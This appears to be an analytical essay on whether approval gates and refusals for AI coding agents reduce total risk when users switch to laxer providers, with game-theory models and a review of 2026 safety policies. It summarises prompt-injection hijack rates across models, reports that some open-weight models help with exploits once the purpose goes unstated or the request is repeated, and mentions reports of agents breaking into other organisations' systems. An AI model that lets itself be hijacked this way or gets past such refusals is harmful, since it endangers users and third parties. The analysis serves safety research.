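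Anthropic may already have the data for a first estimate. Team customers got auto mode by default in August and Enterprise customers did not, so if approval prompts drive people away, cancellations should have fallen more among Team customers. The two groups differ in other ways, such as contract length, so Anthropic would need to compare each group with its own record from before the change. It would also have to ask the customers who left where they went, because a developer who cancels Claude Code may now use a laxer agent, a stricter one, or none.

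## How much switching it takes for a gate to raise total risk

A gate can make one provider's agents safer and still increase harm overall, if enough users leave because of it and the agents they move to are dangerous enough. Several groups have tested the models users might move to, and the results depend heavily on the type of harm. A rival agent may be easier for an outsider to hijack, or more likely to help a user who means harm, and a model can do well on tests of one risk and badly on tests of the other.

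### Agents that outsiders can hijack

The most direct comparison of two gated products is a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on 17 July 2026. In real use, a successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

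| Model | With automated reviewer | With approval checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0.09 (average) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 5.83 | 19.03 |

GPT-5.6 Sol with a gate did much worse against these attacks than Claude without one. A Claude Code user would therefore be safer from them if she turned her checks off than if she moved to Codex and kept its reviewer on. Switching to avoid a gate can also lower risk, as it would for a Codex user who got tired of the reviewer and moved to Claude Code with no checks.

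The size of the gap is uncertain because so few attacks succeeded against Claude. The 5.83 percent rate is 42 successes in 720 attempts, and the 0.09 percent rate is only about 2 in 2,160, if each of the three Claude models faced all 720. The first rate is about 60 times the second, but the true ratio could plausibly be under 20 or over 500.

Anthropic paid for the test and published it to promote its own reviewer, though it didn't see the scenarios before the test. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage. But Trajectory Labs connected both products to the web through its own browser software, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, so the gap may be smaller for a developer whose agent rarely opens a browser. Shortly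 before Anthropic published, OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results.

The test didn't include open-weight models. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) compared two of them with three closed models, all running in OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold. The study's 169 attacks arrived through email, local files, web pages, code repositories and group chats. The last column leaves out the group-chat attacks and is calculated from the study's figures.

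| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Without group chats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 16.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | closed | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | open | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 29.6 | 22.7 |

The two open-weight models fall within the closed models' range of vulnerability. Switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to GLM-5 would have made a user 2.6 times as vulnerable to this set of attacks, while switching from GPT-5.3-Codex to Kimi K2.5 would have made them about 40 percent less vulnerable.

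All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this at least partly to OpenClaw, which passed messages from other group members to the model as if the user had written them, a fault that changing the model doesn't fix. Excluding those attacks raises GLM-5's vulnerability from 2.6 times that of Claude Opus 4.6 to about 11 times, although the larger ratio rests on only three successful attacks against Claude. So the relative risk of the agent a user switches to depends on its scaffold and what it reads, as well as on its model.

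These models are also a generation old. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to read its attack logs, seems harder to hijack than its predecessors. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from NIST's centre CAISI, found that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack it. When CAISI searched with software for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

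### Models that will help an attacker

Refusals matter more than hijacking when the user intends harm. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish running its hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

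In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI reworded them using public tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked for working exploits for known software flaws without stating such a purpose. An attacker can therefore get much the same help by not saying what it is for. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones.

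Anyone who runs the model on her own machine can remove even these refusals. Getting past refusals took less effort with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and that asking again a few times was enough.

To judge whether a gate raises risk by sending attackers from Claude to GLM-5.2, we have to compare the help they get from GLM-5.2 with the help Claude would have given them if the gate didn't exist. Comparing GLM-5.2 with Claude behind its gate overstates the damage, because the gated Claude refuses to help at all.

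CAISI's exploit-building test gives a rough idea of that difference, because CAISI ran the American models with the providers' outer safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted Anthropic model, reached 57.2 percent of the test's goals, GPT-5.5 reached 40.7 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 38.1 percent and GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 percent. An attacker who switches from an unguarded Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2 therefore gets a tool that does a little over half as well on this test. The refusal has still worked if he needs the ability that GLM-5.2 lacks.

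He doesn't always need it. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes no frontier model, so refusing that request mainly costs the provider its chance to notice the user and ban him. A long intrusion into a company's network is much more demanding:

- AISI tested models on a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.
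- Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a test of complete attack scenarios, although its skill on shorter tasks was comparable to that of leading closed models. Its main weakness was keeping going through a long series of dependent steps.
- In July the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 known software flaws, and it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models, with safeguards off, averaged 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

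An open-weight model can thus be more dangerous for misuse that needs only moderate skill, but less dangerous for attacks that need the best model available. Its lower price makes up for a little of its weakness in those attacks. AISI estimates that a long attack run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

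The advantage of closed models is also temporary. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI similarly judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026 and about as capable overall as one from December 2025. A gate on a new capability therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare before attackers can get something similar elsewhere.

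The gap may now be shorter than a few months. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that closed ones made in April. By August, Z.ai was saying that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) put it close to the best American models. Z.ai benefits from sounding capable, but delaying the release is at least some evidence that it meant the warning.

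### Putting a gate around an open model

All of these tests measure models, but an ordinary organisation's risk depends on the whole system it builds. An organisation that moves to an open-weight model can run it in a scaffold that requires approval, limits which files it can reach and records what it does. Zhao and colleagues tested similar safeguards by adding an input filter and a rule-based gate to OpenClaw. The gate blocked suspicious actions or sent them to a person. With both in place, none of their attacks succeeded, and the gate interrupted only 9 of 899 actions in a separate set of harmless tasks.

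The researchers tested this defence only with GPT-5.3-Codex and designed it with their own attacks in mind, so it would surely do worse against unfamiliar ones. But the gate checks what the agent is about to do and doesn't depend on the provider's cooperation, so an organisation could also put it around an open-weight model.

The organisation then has to do work that a provider would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and policy enforcement. Hugging Face has the staff for this, but a two-person start-up that installs OpenClaw with its default settings probably won't do any of it. Switching to the same model can therefore be safe for one user and dangerous for another. These measures don't restrain an attacker, who controls the scaffold and can leave the gate out.

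### The break-even displaced share

We can now work out how much use a gate can displace before it raises total risk. Let ordinary use have a risk of 1 at the careful provider without the gate, *g* behind the gate, and *m* where displaced users go. Let *b* be the share of use that bypasses the gate and *d* the share that is displaced, both as fractions of all use before the gate was introduced.

Use that bypasses the gate keeps its old risk of 1, displaced use has risk *m*, and everything else has risk *g*. Total risk with the gate is therefore

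*b* + *dm* + (1 − *b* − *d*)*g*.

The gate lowers total risk if this is less than 1. When *m* is greater than *g*, that works out as

*d* < (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*) / (*m* − *g*).

The top of the fraction is how much the gate would reduce risk if nobody left. The bottom is how much more risk each unit of use creates if it leaves than if it stays behind the gate.

If *m* is 1 or less, the gate can't raise total risk however many people leave, because everyone who leaves ends up with no more risk than before the gate existed. This was true of the attacker who switched from an unguarded Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2, as long as his attack needed the stronger model. The objection to gates therefore requires showing that the provider people switch to is more dangerous than the careful provider without its gate, not just that it has fewer safeguards.

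Each entry in the table is the displaced share at which the gate stops reducing total risk. The catch rates come from Anthropic's test with a planted command and are 13.6 percent for people and 89 percent for the automated reviewer. The bypass rate is either zero or 25 percent, which is the share of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks off.

| Risk at destination (*m*) | Bypass (*b*) | Person approves (%) | Automated reviewer (%) |
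|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 47 |
| 2 | 25% | 9 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 25% | 2 | 14 |

If the provider users switch to is twice as risky and nobody bypasses the gate, human approval raises total risk once more than about an eighth of use has moved there. With the automated reviewer, the threshold is nearly half.

When a gate catches little, even a small share of users switching to riskier providers can raise total risk. If it catches nothing, *g* is 1 and the break-even share is zero, so total risk rises if even one user switches to a riskier provider.

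The figures in the table are illustrations that treat a catch rate as an equal reduction in risk, so a 13.6 percent catch rate makes *g* equal to 0.864. This is accurate only if the gate catches small and large dangers equally often. On the severity scale that Anthropic used for real sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A reviewer who stopped every minor action but missed every leak could have a high catch rate and leave the risk almost unchanged.

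The values of *m* are also guesses, because nobody has measured the overall risk of moving from one agent to another. Each value has to average over several kinds of harm, weighted by their shares of the ungated risk. Suppose that nine-tenths of that risk comes from the agent's own mistakes, which the rival makes equally often, and one-tenth from prompt injection, to which the rival is 20 times as vulnerable. Then *m* is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9. The factor of 60 in the Trajectory Labs test multiplies a very small risk, and it may be a poor guide to how often either agent deletes the wrong files.

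The value of *d* should be the share of risk that moves elsewhere, not the share of sessions. If 5 percent of sessions leave but they carried 20 percent of the risk, because people doing unusual work met the most prompts, *d* is 20 percent. Weighting by risk may also make bypass less serious than it looks. Many people who turn their checks off do so inside an isolated environment, so if a quarter of sessions run without checks, they might account for much less than a quarter of the risk.

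### Time, and actions nobody can undo

A gate that lowers risk may still not be worth the time it takes. Let *H* be the average loss per session from dangerous actions without a gate, and *c* the time the gate costs per session. Only sessions that stay behind the gate bear that cost, so the gate is worthwhile if

*H* × [(1 − *b*)(1 − *g*) − *d*(*m* − *g*)] > (1 − *b* − *d*) × *c*.

The next table adds displacement to the earlier example of a developer who spends 400 seconds per session on approval requests. It shows how often a dangerous action would have to come up before approval saved time, assuming that a person approves each action, 25 percent of use bypasses the gate, and the alternative is twice as risky.

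| Displaced share | Action costs 10 hours | Action costs 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 session in 12 | 1 session in 1,200 |
| 5% | 1 session in 6 | 1 session in 580 |
| 9% or more | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

The 10-hour column covers actions that take about a day of work to reverse. If even 5 percent of users leave, approval is worthwhile only if something goes badly wrong in at least one session in six, and a developer whose agent was that unreliable would probably stop using it. Requiring human approval of every step therefore doesn't seem worthwhile for reversible actions, whether or not it drives users away.

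The 1,000-hour column is closer to the permanent loss of a company database. Approval takes little time compared with a loss that large, so a gate can be worthwhile even if the danger comes up in fewer than one session in 500.

Higher stakes don't justify a gate in the last row, however. If a dangerous action does 100 times as much harm, the gate prevents 100 times as much harm, but the people it drove away also suffer 100 times as much extra harm. High stakes can therefore justify a slow gate on irreversible actions, but not one that drives away more than the break-even share of use.

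A gate that covers only irreversible actions should drive away much less use. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' tool calls are irreversible, so a developer whose sessions each include 40 tool calls would have to approve something about once every three sessions. That gives her little reason to leave or to turn the gate off. She also has a stronger reason to want the gate when a loss would be irreversible, at least if the data is her own.

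The calculation leaves out idle time, lost concentration and the time users spend setting up a new agent when they switch, all of which would make the gate look worse. It also gives every hour the same weight, but a company might spend 1,000 hours in small pieces to avoid a loss that would put it out of business.

### Displacement in other fields

No one has measured the displaced share for agents, so the closest comparisons are other rules that people can escape by going elsewhere, such as carbon taxes. When one country taxes emissions, some factories may move their production, and their emissions, to a country that doesn't. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. If leakage is below 100 percent, the tax still lowers total emissions.

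The same ratio applies to a gate. Suppose 10 percent of use moves to providers that are twice as risky and 25 percent bypasses the gate. If people approve each action, risk at the careful provider falls from 1 to 0.81, but the use that moves adds 0.20 elsewhere, so leakage is about 106 percent and total risk rises slightly. With the automated reviewer, risk at the careful provider falls to 0.32 and leakage is about 29 percent.

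In the first of these cases, part of the 19 percent drop in harm on the provider's own platform would be risk that had moved elsewhere, but the provider would see only the drop and might reasonably think the gate was a success. Governments can compare emissions in both countries, but an AI company can see only its own logs, not what its former customers' agents are doing. If those customers run an open-weight model themselves, probably nobody else can see that either.

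Age checks on pornography websites are closer to the case of agents, because users can switch in seconds. More than 20 American states have required these checks since January 2023. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) uses Google search data to compare states that passed these laws with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51 percent, and searches for the largest site that didn't comply were up 48.1 percent. Searches for VPN services, which can hide a user's location, were up 23.6 percent.

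Each percentage is measured from that site's own starting point, so the similar figures don't mean that nearly everyone moved to the other site. If the complying site began with 100 searches and its rival with 40, the first would have lost 51 and the second gained 19. Google's data don't give the absolute numbers. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports that searches track actual visits well and concludes that overall consumption probably fell.

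In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) counted hours directly from records of individuals' browsing. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were already at sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, people kept 30 by using a VPN, moved 10 to sites that didn't comply, and gave up 10.

Of the hours that the restrictions affected, 60 percent were therefore bypass, 20 percent were displacement, and 20 percent disappeared. If an hour through a VPN does as much harm as it did before, and an hour at a non-complying site does *m* times as much harm as an hour at a complying one, total harm from these hours is 0.6 + 0.2*m* times its earlier level. It falls only if *m* is less than 2.

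A displaced share of 20 percent would exceed the break-even point for human approval in every row of the table, and for the automated reviewer in the rows where the destination is five times as risky. But approval prompts probably displace a much smaller share. Pornhub and other prominent sites responded to the laws by blocking everyone in the state, which is more like a refusal than an approval prompt. Pornography sites are also more often free and interchangeable than agents are. People still preferred bypassing the block to moving to another site by three to one, even though setting up a VPN takes more trouble than changing an agent's permission settings.

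## How competition limits what providers will require

Before a provider adds an approval requirement, it has to guess how many customers the requirement will drive away. If it expects to lose too many to a rival, it may never add the requirement, or may weaken one it already has. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the provider stands to lose by being lax.

### Two providers and one decision

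Suppose two companies sell similar agents to 100 customers, and each customer brings in one unit of profit. Each company chooses strict approval requirements or lax ones. If they choose alike, they get 50 customers each. If only one is strict, ten of its customers move to the other, leaving the strict company with 40 and the lax one with 60. A lax company also loses an amount *L*, which covers damages and lost trust when its agents do harm. The table shows what one company earns.

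| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Company is strict | 50 | 40 |
| Company is lax | 60 − *L* | 50 − *L* |

If *L* is 4, a lax company earns 56 instead of 50 against a strict rival, and 46 instead of 40 against a lax one. Each company therefore earns more by being lax, whatever its rival does. But if both are lax, each earns 46 instead of the 50 they would earn if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *L* is 15, a lax company earns 45 instead of 50 against a strict rival, and 35 instead of 40 against a lax one, so each company earns more by being strict. The incentive reverses when *L* is 10, because ten customers move.

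Ten customers are a fifth of a strict company's 50, which is probably far more than approval prompts would drive away. If only one customer in 50 would leave, the incentive would reverse at an *L* of 1, so an *L* of 4 would keep both companies strict. We should therefore expect competition to weaken refusals more than approval prompts. However, *L* may also be smaller for prompts. When an agent wipes the files of a customer who turned the prompts off, she bears most of the loss, and the provider can blame her settings.

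*L* includes only the harm the provider pays for. If a lax company's agents did 30 units of damage and customers and strangers bore 26 of those units, *L* would still be 4 and both companies would still choose to be lax.

Real companies choose repeatedly and can react to each other, which may keep them both strict. Suppose *L* is 4 and one company announces that it will stay strict only as long as its rival does. If the rival turns lax, it earns 6 more each month until the first company follows, and 4 less each month after that. If the first company follows after one month, the rival is worse off by the end of the third. If the first company had promised to stay strict unconditionally, the rival could have kept earning the extra 6 indefinitely. A conditional promise can therefore discourage laxity, but only if companies can see how strict their rivals are. It also fails if a third company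 is lax no matter what the others do.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher kind of competition, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

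If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses

*s* = µ/(*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Two teams with an enmity of one half choose complete safety. Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous: if two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to two-thirds.

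In this model the winner takes everything, whereas companies that sell agents share a market and can try to win back customers they lose. The model also has no equivalent of *L*, because a careless winner's disaster hurts every team equally and no court or customer penalizes the winner further. The race model therefore fits decisions about how fast to develop the next AI model better than decisions about whether an agent should ask before a `git push`.

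### Safety policies that mention rivals

If *L* is low, we expect companies to weaken their safeguards, or at least to make them depend on what rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written something like this into their safety policies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Earlier versions said Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reason, which is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

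The old commitment always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy, from 2023, allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second version broadened the exception. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

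The more important change may be to the starting point. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to plan for strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now plans for weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. In the two-company example, two companies following the old approach would both stay strict, because each would relax only if the other did. Under the new approach, both would stay lax because each would be waiting for the other to become strict first.

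This is good evidence that competition weakens promises, since Anthropic says so itself, but weaker evidence that it weakens the safeguards customers already have. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective ones if the cost was comparable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also gives reasons other than competition: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the highest security standards may be impossible for any single company to meet.

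Companies have sometimes pushed each other to be more careful. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have adopted one. But publishing a policy is easy, so this shows less about what companies will do when a safeguard is expensive.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust the requirements in its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.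 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document on legal requirements, still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

If every company had such a clause and kept to it, none could lower its standards first. But a company without one could, and the others could then follow. The condition about overall risk may do little to stop them, because once one dangerous system is widely available, a second adds less risk than the first did. Each company that followed could make the same argument.

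The clause shows that OpenAI has thought about lowering its requirements to match a rival's, not that it has done so.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions later in 2026 seem to go against the prediction. In September, OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models. On 28 September it also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

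On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that announced three kinds of delay:

- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. He says no incident prompted the delay.
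- It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Of the three delays, this is the one that customers would notice soonest.
- It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

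Amodei describes a six-week delay as very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, the delay erases nearly half of a leading company's lead. He estimates that Chinese models are at most 6 to 12 months behind, and six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that gap.

Outsiders can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Anthropic also kept releasing new models, one in September and two on 9 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would spend the six weeks on later stages of training for models it had already pretrained, as part of its normal cycle. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the filing for its stock market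 listing in October. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

If the delays were real, they don't necessarily contradict the two-company example, because *L* may have been high. KTVU lists disclosures between July and September that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' systems. A company whose next agent might do the same could expect lawsuits, stricter laws and frightened customers, so it might hold that agent back even if it cared only about profit.

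That explanation is a little too easy to fit to events, though, because nobody had estimated *L* in advance. We could say it was low when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February and high when it delayed training in the autumn, and no evidence could prove us wrong. A fair test would need an estimate of *L* made before the companies decided.

A comparison with Google helps a little. Google had also disclosed break-ins, but it launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals. If that is right, similar incidents led to different decisions. Google may have thought it had less to lose, or its leaders may have worried less about the danger.

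These pauses are also poor evidence of how providers will handle approval prompts. Delaying pretraining takes nothing away from current customers, but a stricter default would interrupt them from the first session, so a company might accept the delay and still avoid the default. Anthropic had just switched Claude Code's default from manual approval to an automated reviewer, though this did not necessarily make it less safe.

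### What holding back cost

Amodei says that by being cautious, Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but he gives no figure. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model offers a rough check on whether customers punish a provider for holding back a model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. Customers don't seem to have punished this heavily. The newsletter Big Technology reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 1,500 in December 2025 to 11,900 in June 2026. The number spending at an annual rate of over $1 million doubled from 500 in February to 1,000 in April, and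 later passed 1,900.

Holding Mythos back didn't stop Anthropic's growth but may have slowed it, because demand for agents was rising quickly and Anthropic might have gained more customers with its strongest model on sale.

Investors didn't seem to mind the November delays either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. But Tech Trenches notes that a major index was adding the stock at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month, so they already knew much of the news.

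The customer figures all predate the November announcement. A company that releases a model late loses customers only once a rival has something better to sell, and the loss might take months to show up in its accounts. Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

### Rules that bind rivals too

In the two-company example, a rule that binds both companies can make strictness the better choice for each. If *L* is 4, a fine of more than 6 for being lax is enough. If both obey, each keeps its 50 customers and neither pays the fine.

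Companies could also agree among themselves. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that rival developers pause together when one company's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, so that the company does not fall behind its rivals. Competition law may hinder such an agreement without something like the antitrust safe harbour that the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for.

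In September 2026, Anthropic and several other leading companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks its reputation but no legal penalty. The accord therefore adds something to *L*, but perhaps not much.

A less formal commitment from the same month shows how such promises can weaken. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon announced that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI was matching a rival's stricter standard, which the two-company example doesn't predict when *L* is low. But thezvi writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual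 property to protect and the arrangement proved expensive and annoying.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that a person can monitor them, override their output and stop them. This rule applies to everyone who sells such a system in the EU, so a strict provider would not lose customers there to a rival that ignores it. However, the rule does not require a person to approve every action, and the list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary coding agents. The EU has postponed the rule until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

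In his November essay, Amodei asks the US Congress for much stronger rules for leading AI companies. They include mandatory testing, with regulators able to block a release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker objects that the wait would be a large share of any company's lead. But if everyone has to wait, a company that is three months ahead keeps its lead, because it also finishes waiting three months earlier.

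American companies would lose ground only to developers outside the law's reach, mainly in China. The risk of losing ground to these developers is a more serious objection. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with the new rules. In the two-company example, this would keep *L* from falling. Otherwise, a company that passed its official tests might owe nothing for harm the tests missed, and would then have little reason to do more than the tests required.

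### China's draft export controls

China may restrict some of the models users could switch to. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 40 technologies. Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, counts 23 related to AI. The table combines his account with one from the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026).

| Technology or use | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
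| AI with powerful hacking abilities | Export banned |
| Frontier agents used in highly sensitive areas, such as the military | Export banned |
| Other frontier agents | Licence required |
| Frontier models | Licence required |
| Publishing restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Use abroad through an app, an API or a light local installation | No licence |
| Technology that is already public | Exempt |

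A model counts as frontier if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's top ten on some public measure. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have met the training threshold by 20 October, and that only four recent models met the parameter threshold. The ranking condition could cover many more, because the draft doesn't say which rankings count.

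These controls would change almost nothing for a developer who is tired of approval prompts. She could still use a Chinese model through an app or an API, and GLM-5.2 is already public.

China's proposed export rules could matter more to an attacker whom American models refuse. If China stops exporting its models with the strongest hacking abilities, the attacker may have to use an older one, so the American models' refusal would protect more people. But ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives Chinese companies a reason to release new models before the rules become final.

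Much depends on how China would handle the automatic licences. A ministry spokesperson suggested that a company could report a release and go ahead immediately. Colville notes that automatic licences for physical goods usually take ten working days. He thinks the aim is to monitor open-source releases, not obstruct them, but the ministries would gain a way to delay or block them later.

Export controls limit who can obtain an agent, but they don't determine what it may do without asking. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *China's Answer to AI Safety* that Beijing is developing separate safety standards for agents and would rather control them more tightly than slow development. If those standards come to require human approval for serious actions, users who switch to a Chinese agent may face approval requirements similar to the ones they left.

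### Do business buyers reward stricter gates?

In the two-company example, a strict gate only drives customers away. The result can change if some customers prefer strictness. Suppose 10 customers leave a strict company and 12 others join it because they trust it more. The company gains two customers by being strict, so being lax would not benefit it even if *L* is zero.

Anthropic made this claim about large and regulated customers in its NIST filing. In his November essay, Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice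 only to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

Sales figures can't settle whether approval requirements drive users to less careful providers. Big Technology cites data from the finance company Ramp showing that 43.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. The data don't cover approval settings, and buyers could have chosen either company for its coding ability, price or existing contracts.

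In the same figures, only 55.9 percent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.5 percent must have paid both companies, or about half of all paying businesses. These customers can move a task from one provider to the other without signing a new contract, although moving a finished application takes far more work. They might also use a strict agent for sensitive work and a laxer one for everything else.

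Buyers may care more about controlling approval requirements than about how strict the provider makes them. A hospital and a two-person start-up need different settings, and a provider that lets administrators lock approval on or reduce it can sell to both. Companies can also buy separate software that enforces permissions on agents, which Big Technology lists as one layer of business AI systems. A careful buyer can therefore get much of the protection by choosing a lax provider and adding her own approval step, so the strict provider isn't rewarded for offering it.

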